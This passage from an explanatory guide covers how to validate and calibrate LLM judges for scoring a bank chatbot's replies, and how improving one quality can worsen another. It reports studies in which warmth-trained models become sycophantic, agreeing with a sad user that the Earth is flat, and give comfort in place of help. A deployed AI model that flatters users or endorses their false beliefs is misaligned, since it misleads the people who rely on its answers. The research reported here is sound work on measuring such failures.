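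The correction can be large. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 25 language models fill in a questionnaire about their own behaviour and had people rate the models' replies. For verbosity, the models' answers correlated with the human ratings at 0.40. The human ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, so the correction raised the correlation to 0.71. But the 95% interval for the original 0.40 ran from −0.18 to 0.70, and the correction does not reduce that uncertainty. The bank should always report the uncorrected correlation as well.

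To find out whether 0.70 is good enough, the bank can compare the judge with a member of staff. If the three people's errors are independent, a panel reliability of 0.64 implies these correlations:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Judge with the average of all three people | 0.56 |
| Judge with the average of two people | 0.52 |
| One person with the average of the other two | 0.45 |
| Judge with one person | 0.43 |
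| One person with another | 0.37 |

A fair comparison leaves out one person at a time and measures both that person and the judge against the other two. The judge then scores 0.52 and the person 0.45. Comparing 0.56 with 0.37 overstates the judge's lead, because 0.56 is the judge's agreement with the average of three people, which contains less noise than one person's scores and is therefore easier to match.

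A judge can wrongly appear to outperform people if its correlation with the average of several raters is compared with the correlation between individual raters. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) includes one dimension on which pairs of human raters correlated at 0.474. Judges correlated with individual raters at 0.418, slightly worse than people did. Their correlation with the average of three raters was 0.519, which would have made them look better than people.

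The Spearman-Brown formula can also convert the judge's performance into an equivalent number of human raters. One staff member has a reliability of 0.37, and the judge's corrected correlation corresponds to a reliability of 0.70² = 0.49. The judge therefore ranks replies about as well as the average of 1.6 staff members, so it could replace one of the three but not all of them.

None of these figures shows whether the judge is too strict, since correlations ignore severity.

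### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit of essay scoring shows how much a correlation can miss. Twelve models from four providers scored 2,377 student essays, normally three times each, and the model calls cost about $460. Of these essays, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, a national exam in Brazil, with total scores from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were English essays from a 2012 competition, and two trained people had scored each one. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to report only the striking results.

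Here are the results for six of the judges on the Portuguese essays:

| Judge | Correlation with human scores | Average difference from human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | +30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.53 | −40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | −56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.56 | −147 |
| Nova Lite | 0.47 | −148 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | −189 |

All twelve correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer choosing by correlation would see little difference between the judges. Their average severity, however, differed by up to 219 points. For example, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same correlation, but Sonnet scored the same essays 149 points lower on average.

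The human scores for these essays came from practice websites, and the collection doesn't identify the raters. Sonnet may have been too strict or the websites too generous, but the 219-point spread is the same either way. On the English essays, the two trained human raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, while the strictest and most lenient judges differed by 15% to 33%. Such a gap tends to grow with the number of raters, but the standard deviation of the judges' severity was still 8 to 15 times that of the human raters.

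Severity matters most when there is a pass mark. Sunkavalli tried a pass mark of 600 points on the Portuguese essays, and 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed on Nova Lite's.

The remedy is calibration, which means using some human-scored essays to adjust the judge's scores. The simplest version removes the judge's average difference from the human scores. Sunkavalli tested it on essays that had played no part in the adjustment:

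| Calibration | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Average difference, from 10 essays | 167 |
| Average difference, from 30 essays | 162 |
| Average difference, from 100 essays | 160 |
| Average and spread, from 100 essays | 154 |

Calibrating on 30 to 100 essays therefore removed most of the error that calibration can remove. The remaining error, about 150 points, comes from disagreements about particular essays, including noise in the human scores. Even after calibration on 100 essays, Nova Lite put 26% of the essays on the wrong side of the pass mark.

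A single adjustment also can't work for every essay if a judge is harsher on good essays than on bad ones. Sunkavalli found this pattern in two of the four sets of English essays, no such pattern in the third and the opposite in the fourth.

A new version of a model can score more harshly or more leniently than the old one. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points, and moving from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. Three other version changes shifted scores by 19 to 71 points. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its results could fall by 133 points even though its pupils wrote just as well.

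A newer version can also agree less with human raters. Between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the weighted kappa with the human scores fell from 0.36 to 0.25. Partway through the study, Sunkavalli lost access to an older model, Sonnet 4. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would usually reveal four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would take about 100.

Averaging repeated calls made the judges' scores more stable but not accurate. Nine of the judges had a reliability of at least 0.80 across repeated scorings with a single call, and the other three needed the average of two calls. But averaging can't correct a judge that scores 189 points too low every time. On three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge's averaged scores were further from the human scores than the two human raters' scores were from each other.

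Scoring each dimension in a separate request reduced the halo effect in this audit, lowering the median correlation between residuals from 0.31 to 0.16. It helped five of the six judges tested.

Whether judges show more halo than people is unresolved. The first comparison suggested that they might, but the judges and the people scored different essays on different dimensions. When both scored the same essays on the same dimensions, no judge showed more halo than the more susceptible of the two people. Sunkavalli ran this second comparison only after seeing the first result, and says the question needs a new study with the comparison planned in advance.

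### What carries over to chatbot replies

The bank can use the same tests, but its judge's correlation with the human panel may well be lower. Sunkavalli picked essays from across the range of human scores, which tends to raise correlations. Most of the bank's replies are probably decent, so their scores would vary less.

The bank also has to calibrate the judge on its own replies with the final prompt, and recalibrate whenever it rewrites the prompt. It can't rely on someone else's calibration, because changing the prompt can change how severely a judge scores. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones, some judges' severity on the same Portuguese essays changed by as much as 0.79 of a standard deviation. Rewording the instructions hardly changed the ranking of judges by strictness in Portuguese, but changed it considerably in English.

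A shift of 133 points on the essay scale equals about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. That would matter when checking a chatbot against the bank's minimum score of 3, but less when the same judge compares two chatbots.

The choice of calibration method can decide whether a reply passes. Suppose the judge's readability scores for the 50 calibration replies average 4.4, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the panel's scores average 3.6, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Subtracting the 0.8 difference between the averages turns a judge's score of 4 into 3.2, which passes. Also matching the panel's standard deviation gives 3.6 + (4 − 4.4) × 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2.8, which fails. The bank can test both methods on a few calibration replies left out of the calculation and keep the one whose results are closer to the panel's scores. Neither method helps if the judge ranks the replies in the wrong order.

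### Dimensions that suit a judge

A judge can nearly match human raters on one dimension and fall well short on another. Mukherjee and colleagues compared five judges with three human raters per answer on 1,182 chatbot answers in eight Indian languages, covering health, finance and everyday life.

| Dimension | Judge with human | Human with human | Judge's share of human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
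| Task quality | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Hallucinations | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |

The researchers class task quality as objective, because a rater can verify whether an answer does what the task requires, and language and hallucinations as subjective. "Subjective" is an odd label for hallucinations, since a statement is either true or false, but people agreed about them barely more than about language. With only one objective dimension, the study can't establish that the judges did better on task quality because it is easy to verify. The gaps may also be smaller in English, which most models handle better than Odia or Malayalam.

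Contreras found an even wider range of correlations. In the study, 151 people and three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the same 300 replies. The judges' average correlated with the human average at 0.60 for guardedness, meaning how cautious a reply is and how readily it refuses. The correlation was 0.14 for deference, meaning how far a reply sticks to the user's request and withholds its own judgement. Contreras chose the replies to cover the full range of the judges' scores, so both correlations would probably be lower for a random sample.

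People also agreed less about deference, with a rating reliability of about 0.20 compared with 0.43 for guardedness. Correcting for this unreliability gives roughly 0.31 for deference and 0.91 for guardedness, so noise in the human ratings explains only part of the difference.

When Contreras averaged each model's scores over many replies and compared the models, the judges' correlation with human raters rose to 0.78 for guardedness and 0.38 for deference. The bank may therefore be able to trust a judge to compare two chatbots even if it can't yet trust that judge to score a single reply.

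A high correlation can also come from something simpler than the quality being rated. The language-model judges' verbosity ratings for each model correlated at 0.87 with its average reply length in words, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. The judges may have been responding to little more than length, while people apparently also considered other things, such as whether the extra words were useful.

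User-friendliness is the easiest of the bank's dimensions to verify, because the rater checks whether the reply explains each step. Professionalism depends more on taste, so a language-model judge may score it less reliably. If the test confirms this, the bank can use the judge to score user-friendliness and have its staff continue to score professionalism.

### Why agreement among judges is not enough

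Comparing one language-model judge with another is much cheaper than paying human raters, but judges can agree because they make the same mistakes. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between how often judges agreed with each other and how often they agreed with humans. In mid-2025 they worked with Indian health organisations and had members of the public write 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, such as whether papaya leaves help against dengue fever. Three language models answered each question. Native speakers and two judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, then rated the answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness as "yes", "somewhat" or "no".

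Scores from the two judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, correlated with each other at about 0.40, but each judge's scores correlated with the human scores at only about 0.13. The correlation with human scores was lowest for helpfulness, at 0.09 for GPT-4o and 0.02 for Sarvam-M. In direct comparisons, people preferred Qwen3's answers overall, while GPT-4o's judgments favored Sarvam-M's.

The judges gave nearly every answer top marks, which tends to lower correlations. Noise in the human scores may have lowered them too, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Correcting for that noise would raise a correlation of 0.13 to 0.40 only if the reliability of the human scores were as low as about 0.11.

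Mukherjee and colleagues tested 14 judges on the same health answers. When choosing the better of two answers, the judges agreed more with one another (kappa 0.445) than with people (kappa 0.128). This shows that the problem isn't limited to GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, although the evidence isn't independent because the two research teams overlap.

Adding more judges may not help if they share a bias. In a made-up example, real quality accounts for 20% of the variance in every judge's scores, a shared bias towards polished wording for 50%, and each judge's own noise for 30%. Any two judges then correlate at 0.70, but each correlates with quality at only √0.20 = 0.45. Averaging ten judges cuts the noise from 30% to 3% but leaves the bias unchanged. Two such averages would correlate at 0.96, but each would still correlate with quality at only √(0.20 ÷ 0.73) = 0.52. Mukherjee and colleagues found the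 same pattern in real scores, where averaging more judges brought the result closer to what the judges had in common, not to the human scores.

Checking another automatic measure against a judge can mislead in the same way. In the study by Contreras, models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings of their replies and at 0.18 with people's ratings. A developer who had only the judges' ratings would have concluded that the models described themselves fairly well. The difference between the two correlations is barely significant, and would not be significant after correcting for testing five qualities.

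### Judges that match a second human rater

In some studies, a language-model judge agrees with human raters at least as well as the raters agree with one another. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested voice assistants in conversations among several people. In one typical situation, a parent asks the assistant to order a birthday present and keep it secret, and the daughter later asks what is in the parcel. DeepSeek V4 Pro judged each reply against two to four specific pass/fail checks.

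To validate the judge, 11 people marked checks on 216 of the replies. The judge agreed with a person 83% of the time (kappa 0.63), while two people agreed with each other 79% of the time (kappa 0.56). Both comparisons are between individual raters, which is a harder test for the judge than matching an average of several people's ratings. The judge was also about as strict as the people, passing 60.2% of the checks compared with their 61.9%. The researchers reasonably conclude that the judge was statistically indistinguishable from another human rater.

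The annotators saw "the judge's textual evidence", which probably means the transcript that the judge had worked from. If it included the judge's reasons, some annotators may have adopted them, which could have raised their agreement with the judge.

Sunkavalli's audit contains a similar result for one of its four sets of English essays. A judge's scores correlated with one human rater's at 0.69, while a second human's scores correlated with the first's at 0.62. But this judge was the best of 11, on the most favourable set, so some of its lead over the second human may be luck.

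Matching a second rater is also an easy standard to meet when people disagree a lot. In the example of the three staff members, the judge correlated better with a person than two people did with each other, yet its scores captured only half the variance in real professionalism. The *MSI-Bench* result is more convincing because people agreed fairly well and the checks were specific. It is good evidence for using a judge to check whether a reply names the right menu, but weaker evidence for using one to rate professionalism from 1 to 5.

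### What to fix and report

A validation result applies to one model with one prompt, so the bank has to fix both before the final test. *LLJ Cards*, the guide by Chehbouni and colleagues, lists 45 questions for anyone who uses an LLM judge. The questions cover, among other things, the model's family, exact version, size and settings, the date of access, the full prompt, and any calculation that turns the model's output into a final score. A name such as "ChatGPT" is not enough to identify the model, since the provider can change the model behind it.

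Chehbouni and colleagues also recommend reporting the models and prompts that the developer tried and rejected, so that readers can see whether the chosen judge was the first attempt or the best of fifty. They suggest developing the judge on a mix of random and deliberately difficult cases, and deciding beforehand what it must never do. The bank might decide that its judge must never give a 5 for professionalism to a reply that jokes about fraud.

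The report should also describe the panel, since a judge that agrees with staff may not agree with customers, and give the reliability of its scores. The main results need a separate column for each dimension, as in this invented example:

| | Professionalism | Readability | User-friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the rest of the panel, leaving out one rater | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| The rater left out with the rest of the panel | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
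| Judge's average score minus the panel's, before calibration | +0.2 | +0.8 | −0.1 |

With these results, the judge could replace one rater for professionalism and user-friendliness, if the intervals around the figures are narrow enough. Customers should keep scoring readability, because the judge is much worse at it than a customer and its scores are 0.8 points too high. Calibration would correct the high scores but leave the correlation at 0.50.

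A final question from the guide is how often the developer will re-evaluate the judge and when the developer will retire it. The bank could have the judge rescore the same 100 replies every month, and after any announced update, to check whether its severity has changed. The panel should also score a fresh sample a few times a year and whenever the chatbot changes, because rescoring old replies doesn't show how well the judge scores new kinds of reply. If the provider withdraws the model, the bank will have to validate a replacement, so it should reserve some human-scored replies that nobody has used for writing prompts or calibration.

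## How improving one quality can worsen another

Once the bank trusts its scores, it can use them to improve the chatbot. Suppose it tells the chatbot to write more simply. Readability rises, but more replies now leave out a step or give wrong advice. To fix this, the bank needs to know why replies became less complete or accurate as they became easier to read. The qualities may really conflict, the change to the chatbot may have had a side effect, or the wording of the rubric may have created the conflict.

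### Telling the causes apart

Two qualities really conflict when no reply can be high in both. For example, no reply can explain twenty reasons for a declined payment in one short sentence.

Training a chatbot to improve one quality can have the side effect of worsening another. The chatbot then stops writing replies that are good in both, even though such replies are possible. For example, a model trained on friendly conversations may learn to agree with people as well as to be friendly, because friendly people often agree with others.

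A rubric creates a conflict between two qualities when its definition of one penalises what the other requires. For example, if the description of a 5 for readability asked for "relaxed, chatty wording", a reply worded suitably for a formal letter could not earn that score, however easy it was to understand.

Each cause has its own test:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
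| Real conflict | Ask skilled writers for a reply that scores high on both qualities | Nobody can write one |
| Side effect | Train or instruct the chatbot in a different way | The loss shrinks or disappears |
| Wording of the rubric | Score the same replies again with reworded anchors | The conflict disappears, although the replies are the same |

A writer at the bank might produce this answer to the customer with the blocked card:

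> Reply D. We are sorry that we declined your card payment. We stopped the payment because it came from a country where you have not used this card before. To unblock the card, open our app and tap "Yes, that was me". Then try the payment again. If the card still does not work, please call the number on the back.

Reply D would suit a formal letter, explains what was unclear in reply C and names the button to tap, so it earns a 5 on all three dimensions. The three qualities therefore don't conflict for this question. D's only drawback is that it is seven words longer than C. If the writer had failed to produce such a reply, that would have been weaker evidence that the qualities do conflict, because a better writer might have succeeded.

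### Warmth and accuracy

The best-known recent evidence of a trade-off comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026). The researchers took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer tone without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models, from the small Llama 8B to GPT-4o, by training them further on the rewrites.

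The researchers compared each warm model with its original on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked its marking against human judgments. The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of the questions, depending on the task. The warm models made more errors on all four tasks:

| Questions | Increase in errors, in percentage points |
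|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |
| Average, adjusted for model and task | 7.43 |
| Average when the user expressed sadness | 11.9 |
| Average when the user stated a wrong belief | 11 |

In the paper's main example, a user who feels down asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that they think it is. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model sympathises and agrees.

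The abstract gives a much larger increase, of 10 to 30 points, but the paper doesn't explain how the researchers arrived at this range. None of the four task averages for plain questions reaches 10 points, so the range probably describes the worst combinations of model, task and message. The better figure for a typical question is 7.43.

Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write in their press release that warmth training makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", which blurs the difference between percentage points and percent. Suppose a model's error rate rises by 7.43 percentage points, from 20% to 27.4%. It then makes 37% more errors, but its share of correct answers falls by only 9%, from 80% to 72.6%.

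The researchers tested several other explanations for the errors. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies contained more errors. But adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test.

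In the most important control, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations, but with "cold" replies rewritten to be direct, concise and neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't have to make a model less accurate. The researchers acknowledge that the cold and warm replies may have differed in more than warmth, so the control doesn't completely isolate the effect of warmth.

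These results look more like a side effect than a real conflict between warmth and accuracy. The researchers told GPT-4o to keep every fact when it made the replies warmer, which assumes that a reply can be both warm and accurate. They compared only 50 of the rewrites with the originals, so some may have lost facts. The researchers suggest that people often soften the truth to be kind, and that a model trained to sound kind also learns to soften the truth. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, also increased errors, but the increase was smaller and less consistent.

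### A challenge to the warmth study

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argued that the training data was more to blame than the warmth. They fine-tuned three models with about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. One version of the data kept the original replies, another made them all warm, and a third gave each reply a tone to suit its subject. Averaged over the three models, accuracy changed by these amounts:

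| Test | Original tone | Warm tone | Tone suited to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 points | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| Trivia | −7.0 | −6.7 | −8.0 |
| Medical knowledge | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.3 |

The models became less accurate whatever the tone, and the warm replies did no more damage than the originals.

This seems to contradict the cold control, which the main text of the paper by Shi and colleagues doesn't discuss. Both results could be right, because the cold control used larger models, and the only model in the *Nature* study that lost general knowledge was its smallest. Small models may get worse after any fine-tuning on these conversations, while larger ones may get worse mainly after fine-tuning on the warm versions. Testing all the versions of the data on both small and large models would settle this.

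Shi and colleagues also made a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions more closely. When all the replies in it were warm, accuracy on the same three tests fell by only about half a point on average, but scores on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure fell by an average of 15 points. Matching the tone to the task, such as using a firm tone to correct mistakes, gave an average gain of 2 points, although two of the three models still lost some honesty. Most of the damage therefore came from using a warm tone for every task.

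The two studies together suggest that if the chatbot makes more mistakes after training on friendly conversations, the bank should also train a copy on the same conversations without the friendly tone. If the copy makes just as many mistakes, changing the tone won't help.

### Warmth in place of help

A reply can also be warm and contain no false statements, yet give the customer nothing to act on. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) measures this with a deletion test, in which the rater mentally removes every sentence that only offers emotional support and judges whether the rest still answers the question. Removing the apology from reply C leaves all the steps, while the warm but unhelpful invented reply would have almost nothing left.

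Researchers scored 4,134 replies from 18 models to requests for advice. In 130 of the 230 scenarios, a hard fact, such as a deadline that had passed, made the obvious answer wrong. Depending on the model, replies left out useful help in favor of comfort or encouragement in 0% to 37.7% of these scenarios.

Ariel and Laban also tested the OLMo-2 model at different stages of its training, using scenarios in which the user was upset and faced a hard fact. After fine-tuning on example replies, the model failed to give enough help in 52.3% of the scenarios. After further training on which of two replies people prefer, it failed in 13.8%. Such a drop on the same kinds of request is what one would expect if the failures were a side effect of training.

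Chatbots also make the opposite mistake. When users wanted only emotional support, the worst model gave them practical advice 41.9% of the time. So a rubric that deducts points for too much sympathy must first specify what the customer wanted.

### Simpler replies that leave things out

In *REPQA*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on 533 questions that patients commonly ask, such as how to quit smoking. They asked for replies at a sixth-grade reading level with no medical jargon. They measured readability by the Flesch-Kincaid grade and by the percentage of words on a list of 2,058 medical terms.

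The accuracy test used multiple-choice questions, which GPT-4.1 wrote from each original question and its reference answer. GPT-4o-mini then tried to answer them using the chatbot's replies as its source. It was more likely to choose the wrong option if a reply left out the key fact. The test measures whether a reply contains the important information, but a reply that also contains a false statement could still pass.

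Some models wrote replies that were both simple and accurate. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote at about a grade 3 to 5 reading level and scored between 81% and 87% on the four types of question. GPT-4-turbo's replies were slightly harder to read, at about grade 5, and it scored 65% to 79%.

The researchers then trained three smaller models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and learns from the reward each one receives. The reward was higher for replies near a grade 6 reading level and for replies with few medical terms, and it included a penalty for trivial replies. It did not measure accuracy. The table compares Llama 3.1 8B when only asked for plain language with the same model after the most effective version of the training.

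| Type of question | Medical terms, asked | Medical terms, trained | Accuracy, asked | Accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2.7% | 1.4% | 73.0% | 64.8% |
| Facts | 3.5% | 2.0% | 74.6% | 68.0% |
| Definitions | 3.8% | 2.2% | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| Reasons | 4.1% | 2.3% | 82.6% | 75.4% |

The average grade fell only slightly, from 6.1 to 5.7, while the share of medical terms fell by almost half. The missing information therefore seems to have been lost when medical terms were removed rather than when longer sentences were.

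The reply to one question about cholesterol drugs shows how this happens. After the training, it still named statins, the best-known type, but merged fibrates, niacin and several other types into one vague sentence. A patient who takes fibrates would find the new reply easy to read, but it doesn't mention their medicine.

The scoring is partly responsible for this conflict. A sentence such as "Fibrates are another kind of medicine for cholesterol" is easy to read and keeps the detail, but it loses points because "fibrates" is a medical term. A measure that allowed explained terms would remove the conflict. Training made the problem worse because the model could score higher by dropping medical terms than by explaining them.

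Qwen2.5 7B lost more accuracy from simplifying too far than from training with the reward. Its ordinary replies were at about grade 9, with an average accuracy of 86%. When asked for plain language, it simplified past the target to about grade 4.5, and accuracy fell to 76%. Training with the reward raised the level to about grade 5.5 and accuracy to 81%.

*Making Knowledge Accessible*, which compared simplified biomedical texts, found that the relationship between readability and preserving the original meaning also varied between models. Mistral's more readable versions tended to stay closer to the original meaning, with correlations of 0.2 to 0.4. For Qwen, the correlations ranged from −0.2 to 0.1. The bank can't assume that a trade-off found in one model will appear in another.

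### Precise terms and plain words

In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (Im and Färber, 2026), GPT-4o-mini simplified summaries of computer-science papers. Readers from other sciences and engineering compared each simplified version with the original. In 92 comparisons, they found the simplified version easier to understand 73 times and simpler 70 times.

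But the readers couldn't be expected to notice lost precision. One original summary reports a score of "86.6% (F1, sentences <= 40 words)" for a program that analyses sentences. In the simplified version, this became an "accuracy of 86.6%". F1 is a different measure, which combines the share of the program's findings that are correct with the share of all correct answers that it finds. A reader from another field would probably find "accuracy" clearer and have no reason to doubt it.

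Computer scientists then edited 47 of the summaries. In one, they changed GPT-4o-mini's "computer-based dictionary" back to "computational lexicon". The edited summaries were harder to read by the Flesch-Kincaid formula, at grade 13.0 compared with 12.1. Im and Färber did not test whether readers found the edited summaries harder to understand.

Precision and plain wording conflict mainly when the text has to be short, because a writer with room for a few extra words can often include both the exact term and a plain description. For example, the simplified version of one summary describes a problem as "very complex and difficult (NP-hard)", which gives specialists the exact term and other readers a rough idea of what it means.

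When asked which version sounded more natural in English, one reader preferred "arbitrary threshold" to "chosen limit", which they thought sounded slightly informal. This reader took "natural" to mean the usual style of a scientific paper, and plain wording is bound to lose points under that definition. If the question had been which version a colleague would say aloud, the same reader might have preferred "chosen limit".

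### Thorough answers and short ones

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Over-Answer*, collected 363 questions from the website Stack Overflow about the programming languages that engineers use to design computer chips. Each question had a human answer that the asker had accepted. For each question, one of four recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, wrote another answer, and nineteen engineers compared the two answers.

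| Judgment | Human answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Too much background or summary | 5.8% | 69.1% |
| Redundant solutions or other repetition | 4.4% | 65.7% |
| More readable of the two | 35.1% | 58.3% |

The engineers flagged about 69% of the models' answers as verbose, yet more often than not they found the model's answer more readable than the one it was compared with. At least 27% of the models' answers were therefore both verbose and judged more readable.

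This doesn't show that padding makes an answer more readable. The human answers also differed in layout, grammar and amount of explanation, any of which could have determined the engineers' judgments. The engineers knew which answer came from a model, and usually only one judged each question. A better test would compare the same answer with and without its padding.

The researchers built a system that trims the answers. It cut the number of separate solutions by 37% and the length of the surrounding text by 31%. The researchers did not ask engineers whether the trimmed answers were more readable, but an LLM judge's average score rose from 3.71 to 4.67 out of 5 for the solutions and from 3.72 to 4.23 for the surrounding text. They acknowledge that the judge may simply be biased toward short answers. But for the two models they checked, the trimmed answers also matched the accepted human solutions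 slightly better than before, so the system doesn't seem to have cut much that mattered.

Much of the length was therefore avoidable. A conflict remains when the chatbot doesn't have enough information to give one answer. If the bank's chatbot has access to the reason the payment failed, it can give that reason alone. Otherwise, it has to list several possible reasons, ask a question or risk being wrong.

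### Qualities that improve together

Reply C is both clear and courteous. Its nine-word apology makes none of the steps harder to follow. Courtesy this brief need not reduce clarity, though not everyone welcomes it. Caregivers, for example, have had mixed reactions to empathetic language. Ease of reading and comprehension also improved together in the trial of simplified texts by Guidroz and colleagues, where readers found the texts easier and answered more questions correctly.

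Better models can also improve on several qualities at once. Ariel and Laban compared 15 models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies, with how often each model offered comfort instead of help. Higher-rated models made this mistake less often (correlation −0.706).

If a warmer version of a bank's chatbot gives worse advice, the bank should try an instruction such as "Apologise once, then give every step" before accepting the trade-off, which may be avoidable. Shi and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm all the time lowered its accuracy on trivia from 73% to 62%. Telling it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts gave the best trivia result of the eight instructions they tried.

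### Finding losses that style scores miss

The bank's three scores cannot show a loss of accuracy, because a reply that sends the customer to the wrong menu can still score well on all of them. Using more raters, or more careful ones, wouldn't help. Staff can catch such errors with the separate yes/no check, as long as they check the same replies that were scored.

In the *Nature* study, warmth reduced accuracy most when users were sad or stated a wrong belief. So the bank's test should include messages such as "I'm really upset. I think I have to pay a fee to unblock my card, is that right?" A test with only calm, neutral questions would underestimate the loss of accuracy.

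To see a trade-off, the bank can plot each version of the chatbot as one point, with average readability on the horizontal axis and the percentage of accurate replies on the vertical axis. Every version should answer the same questions, and the raters should not know which version wrote which reply. The points might be these, with invented figures:

| Version | Instruction | Readability | Accurate replies |
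|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 3.4 | 92% |
| 2 | Use plain words | 4.0 | 92% |
| 3 | Use plain words and at most 40 words | 4.4 | 84% |
| 4 | Use plain words, be brief and keep every step | 4.3 | 91% |
| 5 | Sound like a friend | 3.6 | 88% |

The point moves right without dropping from version 1 to version 2, so readability improved with no visible loss of accuracy. From version 2 to version 3 it moves right and down, which shows a trade-off: readability improved but accuracy fell. Version 4 is almost as readable as version 3 and far more accurate, so most of that loss was avoidable. The bank can discard versions 1 and 5, because version 2 is at least as good as either on both qualities and better on at least one.

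Small differences between versions may be due to chance. If each version answered 200 questions, the 8-point difference in accuracy between versions 2 and 3 would have a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 14 points, treating the two sets of replies as independent. The 1-point difference between versions 2 and 4 could easily be due to chance.

A correlation across one version's replies can't replace this plot. Easy questions tend to get replies that are both readable and accurate, so the two scores may well rise together within every version, even though accuracy could fall when the bank tries to make replies more readable.

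Ibrahim and colleagues used a different plot, which shows which kinds of message a loss affects. Each point stands for one kind of message, such as a sad one, with the original model's error rate on the horizontal axis and the warm model's on the vertical axis. If a point is above the diagonal, the warm model made more errors on that kind of message. The bank could plot its old and new versions in the same way. If the point for calm customers lies on the diagonal and the point for upset customers lies well above it, the bank should start by reading the replies to upset customers.

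## Combining the scores and testing them against what users value

After plotting the trade-offs between versions of its chatbot, the bank still has to choose one. Many developers choose by a composite score, a single number computed from the scores on several dimensions. The usual composite is a weighted average. The bank multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, using weights that sum to 1. With weights of 0.5 for professionalism, 0.3 for readability and 0.2 for user-friendliness, reply C gets 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8.

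### Weights that change the winner

Here are the composites for replies A, B and C under three sets of weights, using the scores from the bank's rubric:

| Weights (professionalism, readability, user-friendliness) | A (5, 2, 2) | B (2, 5, 5) | C (4, 4, 3) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 | B |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.8 | C |
| 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 3.9 | A |

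The scores are the same in every row, but each reply wins in one of them. A manager who set the weights after seeing the scores could make any of the replies win.

The bank should therefore agree on the weights in advance and then check how much they can change before a different reply wins. Suppose professionalism gets a certain weight, and readability and user-friendliness split the rest equally. B wins if professionalism's weight is below 0.43, C wins between 0.43 and 0.60, and A wins above 0.60. If one manager would give professionalism 0.4 and another 0.5, they can't use the composite to choose between B and C. Reply D, which scored 5 on everything, would win with any weights, so it is often better to look for a reply like D than to argue about the weights.

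Equal weights give more influence to the dimension whose scores vary more. Suppose the bank averages the professionalism and readability scores for each of 200 replies. The standard deviation is 0.3 for professionalism and 1.0 for readability, and the two scores are uncorrelated. Readability then accounts for 1.0 ÷ (1.0 + 0.09) = 92% of the variance in the average, so it almost entirely determines the ranking.

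*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in LLM judges. For each criterion, it compares the judge's average score for replies that meet the criterion with the average for replies that don't. A criterion with a wider gap between these averages influences the total score more, even if all the criteria have equal weights.

Fan and colleagues tried rescaling the scores so that every gap was the same, but with a small judge, Mistral-7B, this reduced the share of groups of replies ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%. One reason is that stretching a narrow gap also magnifies the noise in the scores. Turning each score into a pass or fail and counting the passes ranked only 31.4% of groups entirely correctly, because many replies tied.

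If the professionalism scores hardly vary, the bank should first find out why. If every reply really would suit a formal letter, professionalism should have little influence on the ranking.

### Minimum standards and profiles

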